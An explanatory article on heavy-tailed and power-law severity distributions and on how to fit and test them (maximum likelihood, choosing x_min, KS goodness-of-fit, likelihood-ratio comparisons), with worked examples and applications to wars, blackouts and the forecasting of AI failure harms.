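# Heavy-tailed severity distributions and rare catastrophic failures of AI

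## Severity distributions and heavy tails

A severity distribution describes how often events of one kind cause different amounts of harm, including how quickly events become rarer as the harm increases. Some severity distributions are heavy-tailed, which roughly means that a few events account for much of the total harm and that the worst event on record is a poor guide to the worst still to come. Researchers have found this pattern in wealth, earthquakes, wars and insurance claims. Methods that work for ordinary distributions can go badly wrong for heavy-tailed ones, so it matters to anyone who has to forecast, insure or limit the harm from failures of artificial intelligence (AI) whether those failures also follow the pattern.

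Human heights vary far less than city sizes. The tallest and shortest adult men in the Guinness Book of Records measured 272 cm and 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8, as Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*. New York, with 8 million people in the 2000 census, was more than 150,000 times as large as Duffield, Virginia, with 52. An average therefore describes height well but city size badly. The mean population of an American city, town or village in 2000 was 8,226, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, point out that a significant share of the population lived in places several orders of magnitude larger. A few years of records show about how bad a kind of failure gets if its harm varies the way height does, but they may contain nothing close to the worst if it varies the way city size does.

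### Events, units and frequency

An event is an occurrence that a record-keeper counts once, such as an earthquake, a war or a power cut. Its severity is the harm it does, measured in a stated unit such as deaths, dollars or people affected. Frequency is the number of events of any severity per unit of time or use. The exceedance probability, written P(X ≥ x), is the probability that an event, once it happens, has a severity X of at least x.

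The rate of events above a given size is the frequency of events times the probability that an event exceeds that size. A system with 200 accidents a year, of which one in 1,000 costs a million dollars or more, has an accident that large about every five years. Halving the number of accidents halves that rate but does not change the severity distribution, so accidents can become less frequent while their potential severity stays the same.

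These quantities mean little without a fixed unit of severity, and the choice of unit can change how events rank. Newman's data on wars from 1816 to 1980 give battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. The 1932–1935 war between Paraguay and Bolivia ranks worst on that scale, at 382.4, compared with 141.5 for the First World War and 106.3 for the Second. But the Second World War killed far more people in total than the war between Paraguay and Bolivia.

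The estimated tail also depends on what counts as one event. *Fat-Tailed Distributions* (Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz, 2011) uses an American disaster database that divides the damage from each disaster equally among the counties it struck, so one enormous hurricane appears as many moderate losses. Changes in exposure affect the tail too. Flood insurance claims grow as people build on the coast, and the book's tail estimates for raw claims differ from those for claims per dollar of local income. Anyone who compiles AI failures has to make the same decisions. If one faulty model recommends the same wrong dose in a thousand hospitals, the compiler can record one event with a thousand victims or a thousand events with one victim each, and the tail will differ even though the total harm is the same.

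### Thin tails, heavy tails and power laws

A tail is heavy only by comparison with something, and the usual comparison is with the exponential distribution,

P(X ≥ x) = e^(−rx),

where r is a positive rate and the mean is 1/r. Each further step of fixed size in severity cuts this probability by the same factor. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook, call a distribution heavy-tailed if, for every rate r > 0, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−rx) grows without bound as x increases (formally, its limit superior is infinite). In other words, the exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential, however slow. All other distributions are thin-tailed, or light-tailed. The normal distribution is one of them, and so is the exponential itself, which sits on the boundary.

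A log-normal distribution is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. If that normal distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

P(X ≥ x) = 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and the median is e^μ. Far out, this probability falls roughly as exp(−(ln x)²/2σ²). Since (ln x)² grows more slowly than x, the log-normal is heavy-tailed.

A power law has a density proportional to x^(−α). Because that expression goes to infinity as x approaches zero, and because few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, the definition needs a lower cut-off, x_min, above which the law holds. For α > 1 and x ≥ x_min, Clauset and colleagues give the density as

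p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) · (x/x_min)^(−α),

and integrating it from x upwards gives the exceedance probability:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^(−(α − 1)).

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in severity divides the exceedance probability by the same factor, 10^(α−1), so the graph is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The log-normal bends downwards on the same graph because each tenfold increase divides the probability by a larger factor than the last. Power laws are therefore a subset of the heavy-tailed distributions, and the log-normal is heavy-tailed but not a power law.

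The exponents need care, because the literature uses one letter for two quantities. Clauset and colleagues write α for the density exponent. Let b = α − 1 be the tail index, the exponent of the exceedance probability. Nair and colleagues, like Cooke and colleagues, use the letter α for b, so an "α of 1.5" in their work is a density exponent of 2.5. A third parameter comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and the values above a high threshold. Its standard model for threshold crossings is the generalised Pareto distribution, which Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, set out. Given that an event passes a threshold u, the probability that it passes u by more than y is

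(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

with scale β and shape ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with ξ = 1/b. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential, and a negative ξ puts an upper limit on the size of events. A power law with α = 2.5 thus has b = 1.5 and ξ ≈ 0.67. To add to the confusion, Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, gives the name "tail index" to ξ.

The terminology is as inconsistent as the notation. Some writers use "fat-tailed" for any heavy tail, and others only for power-law tails. Cooke and colleagues list three mathematical definitions in use, the oldest of which requires only that extreme values be more likely than under a normal distribution. "Long-tailed" has a technical meaning close to "heavy-tailed" and a loose one that covers almost any skewed data. Writers can drop both terms without losing anything by using "heavy-tailed" for the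 broad class and "power law" where they mean a power law.

The table compares the three forms with the same median. For an exponential, the probability of reaching k times the median is 2^(−k). For a log-normal, it is 1 − Φ(ln k/σ). For a power law, whose median is 2^(1/b) · x_min, it is ½ · k^(−b). The table uses α = 2 for the power law and σ = 1.4 for the log-normal, so that these two probabilities match at ten times the median.

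| Severity | Exponential | Log-normal (σ = 1.4) | Power law (α = 2, b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 × median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| At least 100 × median | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 1,000 × median | 1 in 10^301 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| Mean | 1.4 × median | 2.7 × median | infinite |

Suppose a system produces 1,000 events a year. An event a thousand times as severe as the median would occur about every two years under the power law, about every 2,500 years under the log-normal, and practically never under the exponential. But the power law and the log-normal agree at ten times the median, which is where most of the larger events in a modest data set lie, so telling them apart is a serious statistical problem.

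The probability of a severe failure depends on the distribution's parameters as well as its family. A power law with α = 3 gives probabilities of 1 in 200, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2 million for the same three sizes. The log-normal in the table is ten times as likely to produce each of the first two sizes and only slightly less likely to produce the last. A wide log-normal can therefore be more dangerous than a power law over the sizes that concern a planner.

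### Infinite means and variances

A power law with α ≤ 2 has no finite mean. When α = 2, events between 10 and 100 units are a tenth as common as events between 1 and 10 but ten times as severe, so both bands add the same amount to the mean. Every higher tenfold band adds that amount too, so the sum grows without limit. Each band adds more than the one below it when α is less than 2, and less when α is greater than 2, in which case the mean is finite and equals x_min · (α − 1)/(α − 2). The variance depends on the square of severity, so by the same reasoning it is infinite for α ≤ 3. In the other conventions, the mean is infinite for b ≤ 1 or ξ ≥ 1, and the variance for b ≤ 2 or ξ ≥ ½. The log-normal has a finite mean and variance for any σ.

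Exponents this low are common in published fits. Newman estimates α for twelve data sets. Eight of the estimates are below 3, and three of those are below 2: wars (1.80), solar flares (1.83) and American family names (1.94). Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect estimates for losses. Converted to b, these range from 0.6 to 0.7 for nuclear accidents and for cyber losses, and from 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes. For banks' operational losses, such as fraud and system failures, they range from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of those eight estimates are below 1, but only two are significantly so at the 95% level. These figures also depend on a power law being the right model, and Newman considers some of his twelve cases unconfirmed.

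Any observed set of losses has a finite average, but another set from the same source can have a very different one. Newman explains that the sample mean may be small on any particular occasion but must occasionally be huge, so it is of little use in predicting the next sample. Cooke and colleagues suggest an experiment in which one draws random numbers between 0 and 1 and takes their reciprocals, which follow a power law with b = 1. In their run of 1,000 draws, the average tended upwards, while the average of 1,000 draws from an exponential distribution settled near its true value.

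A rising average of this kind looks like a trend. The same researchers plotted the running average of American property damage from natural disasters for 2000–2008, and it rose. When they shuffled the events into random orders, the same data produced quite different curves, and they concluded that a single plot of this sort cannot support a firm judgment. The temptation to discount the largest losses is strong. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, the actuaries of the US National Flood Insurance Program gave the 2005 losses a weight of 1% in their historical average so that 2005 would not overwhelm the earlier years.

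When b is between 1 and 2, the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The sample average still converges to the mean, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean, so Cooke and colleagues are wrong to write that it does not converge in this range. But convergence is slow. The typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1−1/b)), where n is the number of events, compared with n^(−1/2) for a thin-tailed quantity. Halving the error takes four times as many events for a thin-tailed quantity, eight times as many at b = 1.5, and about two thousand times as many at b = 1.1. When there are too few events, the average is usually too low, because most samples contain none of the rare, very large events that raise the true mean.

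### Dominance by the largest event

Suppose two independent accidents together cause 1,000 units of loss. Either both were large or one was enormous, and the shape of the tail determines which is more likely. Under a power law with b = 1 and x_min = 1, the chance that both accidents cause at least 500 units of loss is 1 in 250,000. The chance that at least one causes 1,000 or more is about 1 in 500, which is 500 times greater. Mathematicians call this the principle of a single big jump. For n independent events of this kind, the ratio of the probability that the total exceeds x to the probability that the largest alone exceeds x approaches 1 as x grows.

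*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) illustrates the difference between heavy and light tails with the Weibull distribution, whose exceedance probability is exp(−x^k) and whose tail is heavy for k < 1. When two draws have a very large total, one supplies nearly all of it if k < 1, and each supplies half if k > 1. The principle does not require a power law, since *The principle of a single big jump* also covers the log-normal and the heavy-tailed Weibull. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) argues that disputes over the exact form of a tail do not matter for this purpose.

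Over a long record of events, though, the form of the distribution matters. Corral notes that as events accumulate, the largest event's share of the total tends to zero if the mean is finite, but not under a power law with b < 1. For the log-normal that describes historical epidemics, the share falls rather slowly, so a few centuries of epidemics may show one outbreak far larger than the others under either form.

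The exponent α also determines how much of the total harm the worst events cause. Newman shows that, for α > 2, the worst fraction P of events causes a fraction P^((α−2)/(α−1)) of the total harm. The worst 1% of events cause 22% of the harm at α = 2.5 and 66% at α = 2.1, compared with less than 6% under an exponential distribution.

The largest event also grows with the number of events, n. Setting the exceedance probability equal to 1/n gives a typical maximum of x_min · n^(1/b). Ten times as many events therefore make the maximum about 10 times as large when b = 1 and about 35 times as large when b = 0.65. Under an exponential distribution, they add only about 3.3 medians to the maximum. If severity is heavy-tailed and a technology's use grows tenfold, its worst event should be larger even if each use is exactly as safe as before.

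A related quantity is the mean excess: given that an event passes a threshold u, by how much does it pass it on average? For an exponential distribution the answer is 1/r at every threshold. For the generalised Pareto distribution, Ghosh and Resnick give it as

M(u) = β/(1 − ξ) + (ξ/(1 − ξ)) · u,

for ξ < 1, and when ξ is positive this is a rising straight line. Its slope equals 1/(b − 1). At b = 1.5 the slope is 2, so for a pure power law the events that kill more than 1,000 people kill 3,000 on average, and those that kill more than 10,000 kill 30,000. For b ≤ 1 the mean excess is infinite at every threshold. The log-normal's mean excess rises too, though less than in proportion to u. Protection built to the size of the worst past event will, under any of these heavy tails, face a larger shortfall the higher that event was.

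Cooke and colleagues calculate the probability that a new record is at least twice the old one. For normally distributed data, it is 23% after ten observations and 0.2% after a hundred. Under a power law with b = 1, it is one half, however many observations there are. Hurricane Andrew, at $41.5 billion in 2011 dollars, was the costliest American hurricane until Katrina, which cost $91 billion.

### Ceilings on harm

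Real harms have an upper limit. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, and a financial loss cannot exceed the world's wealth. Real severity distributions must therefore have truncated tails, which follow a heavy-tailed form up to some size and then fall off sharply or stop. A distribution with a truncated tail always has a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb accept this in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), where they describe epidemic deaths as having an "apparently" infinite mean and take the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion as the upper bound.

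When the uncapped mean is infinite, a ceiling on deaths makes it finite, but its value then depends largely on the ceiling chosen. Suppose deaths follow a power law with x_min = 1,000 and b = 0.7. The mean is about 16,000 with a ceiling of one million deaths and about 272,000 with a ceiling of eight billion, while the median is roughly 2,700 in both cases. The ceiling hardly matters when the uncapped mean is finite. With b = 1.5, for example, the mean is about 2,900 with the lower ceiling and 3,000 with the higher one. An infinite mean in a fitted model is therefore best read as a sign that any estimate of the mean will depend heavily on the ceiling.

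Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models on practical grounds. They argue that such models often fit the data better, and that capping them or attaching a lighter tail can give varying or even misleading results. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, prefer to keep the bound and replace the abrupt cut with a smooth transformation that lets them compute a finite mean. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), this procedure yields a mean for war deaths almost three times the sample average at the lower thresholds. *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments* (2020), a reply to the epidemic paper, argues that the transformation is itself an arbitrary choice of tail. Infinitely many other tails are possible, each with its own mean, and a simple truncated power law gives a lower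 mean. The objection seems right, and it applies to any method that extrapolates from moderate events, because those events carry almost no information about where the tail ends.

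## Fitting and testing a power law

Anyone can fit a power law to any set of losses and get an exponent, even if a power law didn't produce the losses. A published exponent therefore means little without evidence that the model suits the data. Clauset and colleagues set out a procedure, now popular in many fields, for getting that evidence. The analyst estimates the density exponent α and the lower cut-off x_min, tests whether the fitted power law could plausibly have produced the data, and then compares it with rivals such as the log-normal. Clauset and colleagues mainly combined existing components into one routine and added a method for choosing x_min.

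### Straight lines on log-log plots

The older way to fit a power law, which goes back to Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, is to plot the data on two logarithmic axes, look for a straight line and read the exponent from its slope. A power law gives a straight line, so a large sample whose plot bends sharply did not come from one. But other distributions also look straight over the range of a typical data set.

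A straight line on logarithmic axes is necessary for a power law but not sufficient, because samples from other distributions can also look straight. For a log-normal, the slope of the density at severity x on these axes is −(1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²), so the quantity in the outer brackets acts as a local value of α. With μ = 0.3 and σ = 2, that value rises only from 1.60 at x = 15 to 2.18 at x = 150. In a sample of 100 events above 15, only about eight will exceed 150, so the bend is hard to see. Clauset and colleagues plotted 100 values above 15 from each of this log-normal, a power law and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

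Even when the data follow a power law, the slope can be a bad estimate of the exponent. The same researchers drew 10,000 continuous values and 10,000 whole numbers from power laws with α = 2.5 and x_min = 1, and estimated α in several ways. The table gives each estimate with the standard error calculated by that method.

| Method | Whole numbers | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Line through histogram, equal bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.39 ± 0.05 |
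| Line through histogram, logarithmic bins | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 1.19 ± 0.02 |
| Line through exceedance plot, equal bins | 2.37 ± 0.02 | 2.480 ± 0.004 |
| Line through exceedance plot, no bins | 2.570 ± 0.006 | 2.4869 ± 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood, version for that type of data | 2.49 ± 0.02 | 2.50 ± 0.02 |

The histogram estimates are far too low, partly because most equal-width bins far out in the tail are empty and drop out of the fit, since zero has no logarithm. Each remaining bin there holds at least one value, which is more than expected, so these bins lie above the true line and make the fitted line too flat. At the true α of 2.5, the mean is three times x_min and about 1 event in 32,000 is at least a thousand times x_min. At the estimated α of 1.39, the mean is infinite and about 1 event in 15 is that large.

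Fitting a line to the exceedance plot gives much better estimates, but the reported errors are too small because the regression formula assumes independent points. Each point counts all the larger events, so neighbouring points share most of their data. The estimate of 2.4869 is only 0.013 too low, yet that is more than 40 times its reported error, and the regression output doesn't reveal the problem. The fitted line also need not equal 1 at x_min, where the exceedance probability must be 1.

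Researchers often cite a high R², the share of variance the line explains, as support for a power law. In *So, You Think You Have a Power Law, Do You?*, Shalizi (2010) simulated 500 samples at each of several sizes and found that R² for log-normal data approaches a limit above 0.9. A low R² would count against a power law, but analysts rarely see one, whatever the true distribution. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen had also found in a simple experiment that line fits were biased and inaccurate, and recommended maximum likelihood instead.

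### Estimating the exponent

Maximum likelihood picks the parameter value under which the observed data would have been most probable. Suppose for now that x_min is known and that n losses x₁, …, x_n lie at or above it. If the losses are independent, their joint probability density is the product of the individual densities, and its logarithm is

L(α) = n ln(α − 1) − n ln x_min − α Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

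At the maximum, the derivative with respect to α is zero:

n/(α − 1) − Σ ln(x_i/x_min) = 0.

Solving for α gives the estimate, which carries a hat to distinguish it from the true value:

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/x_min).

If severity follows a power law, ln(x/x_min) follows an exponential distribution with rate b = α − 1 and mean 1/b. The formula therefore estimates the tail index b as one divided by the average logarithm. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) describes the equivalent in extreme value theory, Hill's estimator, which is the average logarithm itself and so estimates ξ = 1/b.

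The standard error comes from the sharpness of the peak in L(α). The second derivative is −n/(α − 1)², and the square root of the reciprocal of its size, taken at the estimate, is

(α̂ − 1)/√n.

If the likelihood has a sharply curved peak, slightly different values of α would make the data much less probable, so the estimate is precise. The estimate and its error formula both treat every event as an independent draw from one distribution. If a dataset records one model's fault as many separate events, n is larger than the number of independent draws, and the formula understates the error.

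Take seven losses of 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 40 units, with x_min = 1. Their natural logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.10, 1.61, 2.30 and 3.69, which add up to 9.98. Then

α̂ = 1 + 7/9.98 ≈ 1.70,

and the standard error is 0.70/√7 ≈ 0.27. Taken at face value, this is a power law with a tail index of 0.70 and an infinite mean.

Seven losses are too few to support that conclusion. The error formula holds only for large samples. For small ones, Clauset and colleagues give exact results that apply when x_min is fixed in advance. If the true α were 1.70, estimates from samples of seven would average 1.82, with a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of the formula's 0.27. The exact 95% confidence interval for these losses runs from 1.28 to 2.31, so the mean may be finite or infinite. The probability that a loss reaches 1,000 units is 1 in 7 at the lower end of that interval and about 1 in 8,400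 at the upper end. The estimate also depends too heavily on single losses. It rises to 1.95 without the loss of 40 and falls to 1.57 if that loss is replaced by one of 400.

A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the fitted exponent still would not show whether the losses follow a power law. The formula depends on the losses only through their geometric mean, as *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out, so any sample with the same geometric mean gives the same exponent. The geometric mean here is 4.16, so seven identical losses of 4.16 units would also give α̂ = 1.70 with an error of 0.27, even though identical losses do not follow a power law.

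Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 observations above x_min for a reliable estimate of α. With 50 observations, the average bias is about 1%, but the random error is much larger. If α = 2.5, the standard error is 0.21, so a 95% interval covers roughly 2.1 to 2.9. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes 225 observations.

Deaths and numbers of people affected are whole numbers, and they need a different formula. The probability of exactly x is then x^(−α)/ζ(α, x_min), where the generalised zeta function ζ(α, x_min) is the sum of k^(−α) over all whole numbers k from x_min upwards. No exact formula gives the best α in this case, so a computer has to search for it. A good approximation treats the whole numbers as rounded continuous values:

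α̂ ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i/(x_min − ½)).

This approximation is accurate to about 1% once x_min is 6 or more. The continuous formula, used unchanged, is badly wrong at small values. For the whole numbers in the test with α = 2.5 and x_min = 1, it gave an estimate of 4.46, because about three quarters of the values were equal to 1 and contributed a logarithm of zero, which made the sum far too small. It needs an x_min of about 100 to be accurate to 1%. An analyst who used it on accidents that mostly kill one or two people could therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster.

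### Choosing the lower cut-off

In practice no one knows x_min in advance. If the analyst sets it too low, the fit includes events that do not follow the power law, which biases the estimate of α. If the analyst sets it too high, the fit discards valid data and the random error grows. The first mistake is more serious. Clauset and colleagues fitted 5,000 synthetic data sets of 2,500 values each, with a true x_min of 100. The average estimate of α moved away from the true value quickly as the assumed x_min fell below 100, but only slowly as it rose above 100.

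Many analysts choose the cut-off by eye, at the point where the plot starts to look straight or where the estimate of α settles down. Maximum likelihood cannot replace their judgment directly, because each candidate cut-off leaves a different set of observations, and likelihoods for different sets of data are not comparable. The alternative is to choose the cut-off at which the data above it most resemble a power law. The measure of resemblance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance,

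D = max |S(x) − P(x)| over x ≥ x_min,

where S(x) is the share of the retained observations that are at least x and P(x) is the exceedance probability under the fitted power law. In other words, D is the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the fitted one. For the seven losses D is 0.12, because the fitted power law puts 12% of losses below 1.2 and the record has none there.

The analyst tries each observed value as a candidate for x_min, discards everything below it, estimates α from the rest and computes D. The candidate with the smallest D becomes the estimate of x_min. A candidate that is too low gives a large D because some of the remaining data don't follow the power law. One that is too high also tends to give a large D, because it leaves few values, and a small sample deviates more from any curve by chance.

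To test this method, Clauset and colleagues generated data that followed a power law above x_min and an exponential below it, joined smoothly so that the change was hard to detect. The method estimated x_min well from sets of 50,000 values, though its estimates were slightly high for continuous data. Accuracy depended on the number of values in the power-law part, and good results needed about 1,000 of them. If the tail contains 5% of all events, that requires a record of 20,000 events. Fewer tail values may be enough when the change at x_min is more abrupt.

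Some distributions have no true x_min. For example, a density proportional to (x + k)^(−α), the form of the generalised Pareto distribution when ξ is positive, gets closer to a power law as x increases but never exactly follows one. In tests on such data, the method's estimates of α still appeared to approach the correct value as the sample grew.

The estimate of x_min is uncertain, and the analyst can measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap. The analyst draws n values at random from the data, with repeats allowed, estimates x_min and α again, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimates would vary between samples. The uncertainty can be large. For the war data, the estimated cut-off is 2.1 ± 3.5 battle deaths per 10,000 people. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and report that the KS method tends to set it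 higher than would be optimal.

A high cut-off also changes what the fit describes. The fitted curve gives the probability that an event reaches x once it has passed x_min. To get the probability for any event, one multiplies by the share of events in the tail:

P(X ≥ x) = (n_tail/n) · (x/x_min)^(−b),

where n_tail is the number of observations at or above x_min. Suppose 5% of failures pass a cut-off of $1 million and b = 1. A failure then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of costing $100 million or more. Someone who forgot the first factor would put it at 1 in 100.

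### Testing whether the power law is plausible

The smallest possible D may still be too large for a power law to be believable. Even data from a true power law stray from the curve, so the analyst has to find out how far they usually stray. Clauset and colleagues do this by simulation:

1. Fit α and x_min to the n observations and record the distance D.
2. Build a synthetic data set of n values. With probability n_tail/n, draw a value from the fitted power law. Otherwise, pick one of the observed values below x_min at random.
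3. Estimate α and x_min afresh for the synthetic set, and measure its distance from its own best-fitting power law.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the fraction of synthetic sets whose distance is larger than D.

If r is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then x_min(1 − r)^(−1/(α−1)) is a random draw from the power law. With the exponent estimated from the seven losses, an r of 0.5 gives a loss of 2.7 and an r of 0.99 gives a loss of about 710.

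Step 3 is easy to get wrong. The analyst chose the fitted curve to lie close to the real data. If each synthetic set were measured against that same curve instead of one fitted to the set itself, the synthetic distances would be larger, and the power law would seem to fit the real data better than it does. Standard tables for the KS test have the same problem because they assume that the analyst fixed the curve before seeing the data. Goldstein and colleagues published a corrected table for exponents estimated by maximum likelihood. Simulation can also account for the choice of x_min.

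The number of synthetic sets depends on how precise the p-value has to be. A fraction estimated from N sets has a standard error of at most 1/(2√N), so N = 1/(4ε²) sets are enough to keep the error within ε. For accuracy to two decimal places, ε is 0.01 and N is 2,500.

The test rejects the power law if p ≤ 0.1. Many readers are used to seeing a small p-value as good news, because in most experiments it is evidence against a hypothesis the researcher hopes to discard, such as that a drug has no effect. Here the hypothesis is the power law itself, so a small p is evidence against the power law. A p of 0.03 means that only 3% of data sets drawn from the fitted power law would lie as far from their own fitted curves as the real data do. Using a threshold of 0.1 instead of the more common 0.05 makes the test harder for a power law to pass, but it also means rejecting about one true power law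 in ten. In Shalizi's example of links to weblogs, p was 0.066, which fails at 0.1 but would have passed at 0.05.

A large p is much weaker evidence. It is not the probability that the power law is true, and it may only reflect a shortage of data. For example, seven points seldom lie within 0.12 of a fitted curve, so with x_min fixed at 1 the power law would easily pass the test on the seven losses, but so would a log-normal.

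Clauset and colleagues ran the test on samples of different sizes from the same power-law, log-normal and exponential distributions whose plots had all looked straight. With 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value was above 0.1 for all three, so the test could not distinguish them. With larger samples, it stayed above 0.1 for the power law and fell towards zero for the other two. The number of observations needed to reject the wrong model also rose with x_min, because a higher cut-off leaves fewer observations to test. A record of 100 AI failures could therefore pass the test even if their severities followed an exponential distribution, under which extreme losses are practically impossible.

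Many studies omit the goodness-of-fit simulation. According to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018), many researchers claim to use the method when they have only fitted an exponent by maximum likelihood. Software makes the omission easy. The introductory example on the PyPI page for powerlaw, a Python package, estimates α and x_min from six numbers and compares the fit with a log-normal, but doesn't run the simulation.

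### Comparing the power law with its rivals

When a power law passes, another distribution may still fit as well or better. The analyst could run the same simulation for each rival, but a direct comparison is easier and tells more. It starts by fitting the rival to the same observations above x_min, again by maximum likelihood. If p₁ is the density under the power law and p₂ the density under the rival, the log-likelihood ratio is

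R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)].

R is positive when the power law fits better and negative when the rival does. Both densities must integrate to 1 above x_min, since otherwise one model would have an unfair advantage from spreading its probability over a different range.

An R close to zero could easily have had the opposite sign in another sample. Vuong (1989), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests for Model Selection and Non-nested Hypotheses*, developed a test of whether the sign is reliable. R is a sum of n independent terms, one per observation, so if the two models are equally close to the truth, R is approximately normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the individual terms. The p-value is the probability that this distribution would give an R at least as far from zero, in either direction, as the one observed. Even if both models are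 wrong, the test shows which is closer to the truth.

For the seven losses, measured from x_min = 1, the best-fitting exponential has a mean excess of 7.96 units. The log-likelihood is −19.5 for the power law and −21.5 for the exponential, so R ≈ 2.06 and the data are about eight times as probable under the power law. The losses of 5 and 10 are more probable under the exponential, and the other five under the power law. The seven terms that sum to R have a standard deviation of 0.81, so R is only 0.96 of its own standard deviations from zero and p ≈ 0.34. Seven losses are too few to distinguish a power law even from an exponential, although the normal approximation behind this p-value is also crude for a sample this small.

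The p-value in this comparison has a different meaning from the one in the goodness-of-fit test. A small p, which Clauset and colleagues again set at below 0.1, means that the sign of R is reliable, and it counts against the power law only if R is negative. A large p means that the data are not enough to tell which model fits better, and the goodness-of-fit test has no equivalent result. Even when one model fits reliably better than the other, both may fit badly.

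In simulations, using the p-value greatly reduced the number of mistakes. Clauset and colleagues drew 1,000 samples of each size from a power law and another 1,000 from a log-normal, and classified each sample by the sign of R alone. The error rate was high for samples of moderate size. When they classified only samples with p below 0.05, errors fell to a few per thousand, even for quite small samples. This rule leaves many samples unclassified.

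The log-normal is usually the first alternative to compare with a power law. The powerlaw documentation on PyPI calls it the simpler explanation, because multiplying random positive quantities is enough to produce one. It also recommends checking the fitted parameters. Sometimes a log-normal fits better than the power law only if μ is very low, which puts the median, e^μ, far below any observed loss. Whether that is plausible depends on the process that generated the data. Other standard alternatives are the exponential and the stretched exponential (Weibull) distributions.

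One rival needs separate treatment. A power law with an exponential cut-off has a density proportional to

x^(−α) · e^(−λx).

A power law with an exponential cut-off behaves like a pure power law for severities well below 1/λ and falls off exponentially above that, so it is a simple model of a truncated tail. The pure power law is the special case λ = 0, so the two models are nested. The larger family always fits at least as well as the smaller one, so R can never favour the pure power law, and the analyst has to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. If λ is really zero, the two fitted curves converge and Vuong's normal approximation fails. Twice the improvement in log-likelihood then follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. An improvement of about 1.35 corresponds to p = 0.1, and a larger one counts as evidence for the cut-off.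 A smaller one does not show that the tail continues without limit, because a cut-off far above the largest recorded loss has almost no effect on the data.

How much an undecided comparison matters depends on the purpose. In a blog post, *So You Think You Have a Power Law* (2007), Shalizi suggests that researchers often need to know only that a tail is heavy, and could then estimate the distribution without assuming a particular form. The form does matter for estimating how common enormous events are, because models that agree over the range of the data can differ greatly beyond it. Analysts can then at least report the estimate under each model that the tests did not rule out.

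## What the tests found, and disputes over the method

Clauset and colleagues ran their procedure on 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. Seventeen passed the goodness-of-fit test. The seven that failed covered earthquakes, forest fires, the fortunes of the 400 richest Americans, the sizes of web downloads, hits on websites, links to websites, and the metabolic network of a bacterium. For most of the seventeen, another distribution fitted about as well, so passing was not strong evidence of a power law. Critics have since argued that the test rejects true power laws, and that a power law that passes may explain nothing.

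### Results for the 24 data sets

The verdict on each data set combines the goodness-of-fit test with the comparisons against rival distributions. "Good" means that the power law fits and no rival considered is plausible. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* were rated "good". Ten data sets were rated "moderate", which means that the power law fits but so do other distributions. Another ten were rated "with cut-off", and three were rated "none". The table gives the results for five kinds of harmful event, where α̂ is the density exponent.

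| Data set and unit | Events | Events in tail | α̂ | p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US blackouts, 1984–2002 (customers affected) | 211 | 59 ± 35 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | moderate |
| Wars, 1816–1980 (battle deaths per 10,000 people) | 115 | 70 ± 14 | 1.7 ± 0.2 | 0.20 | moderate |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 (deaths) | 9,101 | 547 ± 1,663 | 2.4 ± 0.2 | 0.68 | moderate |
| Fires on US federal land, 1986–1996 (acres) | 203,785 | 521 ± 6,801 | 2.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | with cut-off |
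| California earthquakes, 1910–1992 (amplitude) | 19,302 | 11,697 ± 2,159 | 1.64 ± 0.04 | 0.00 | with cut-off |

The fitted tail contains about 60% of the wars but only 1 in 400 of the fires. For terrorist attacks, the uncertainty in the tail count is three times the count itself, so a slightly different sample could have produced a very different lower cut-off. The wars and the blackouts each have fewer than 100 events in the tail, and samples that small usually pass the test even when the data are exponential. However, the data on telephone calls also passed, with about 100,000 customers in the tail and a p of 0.63.

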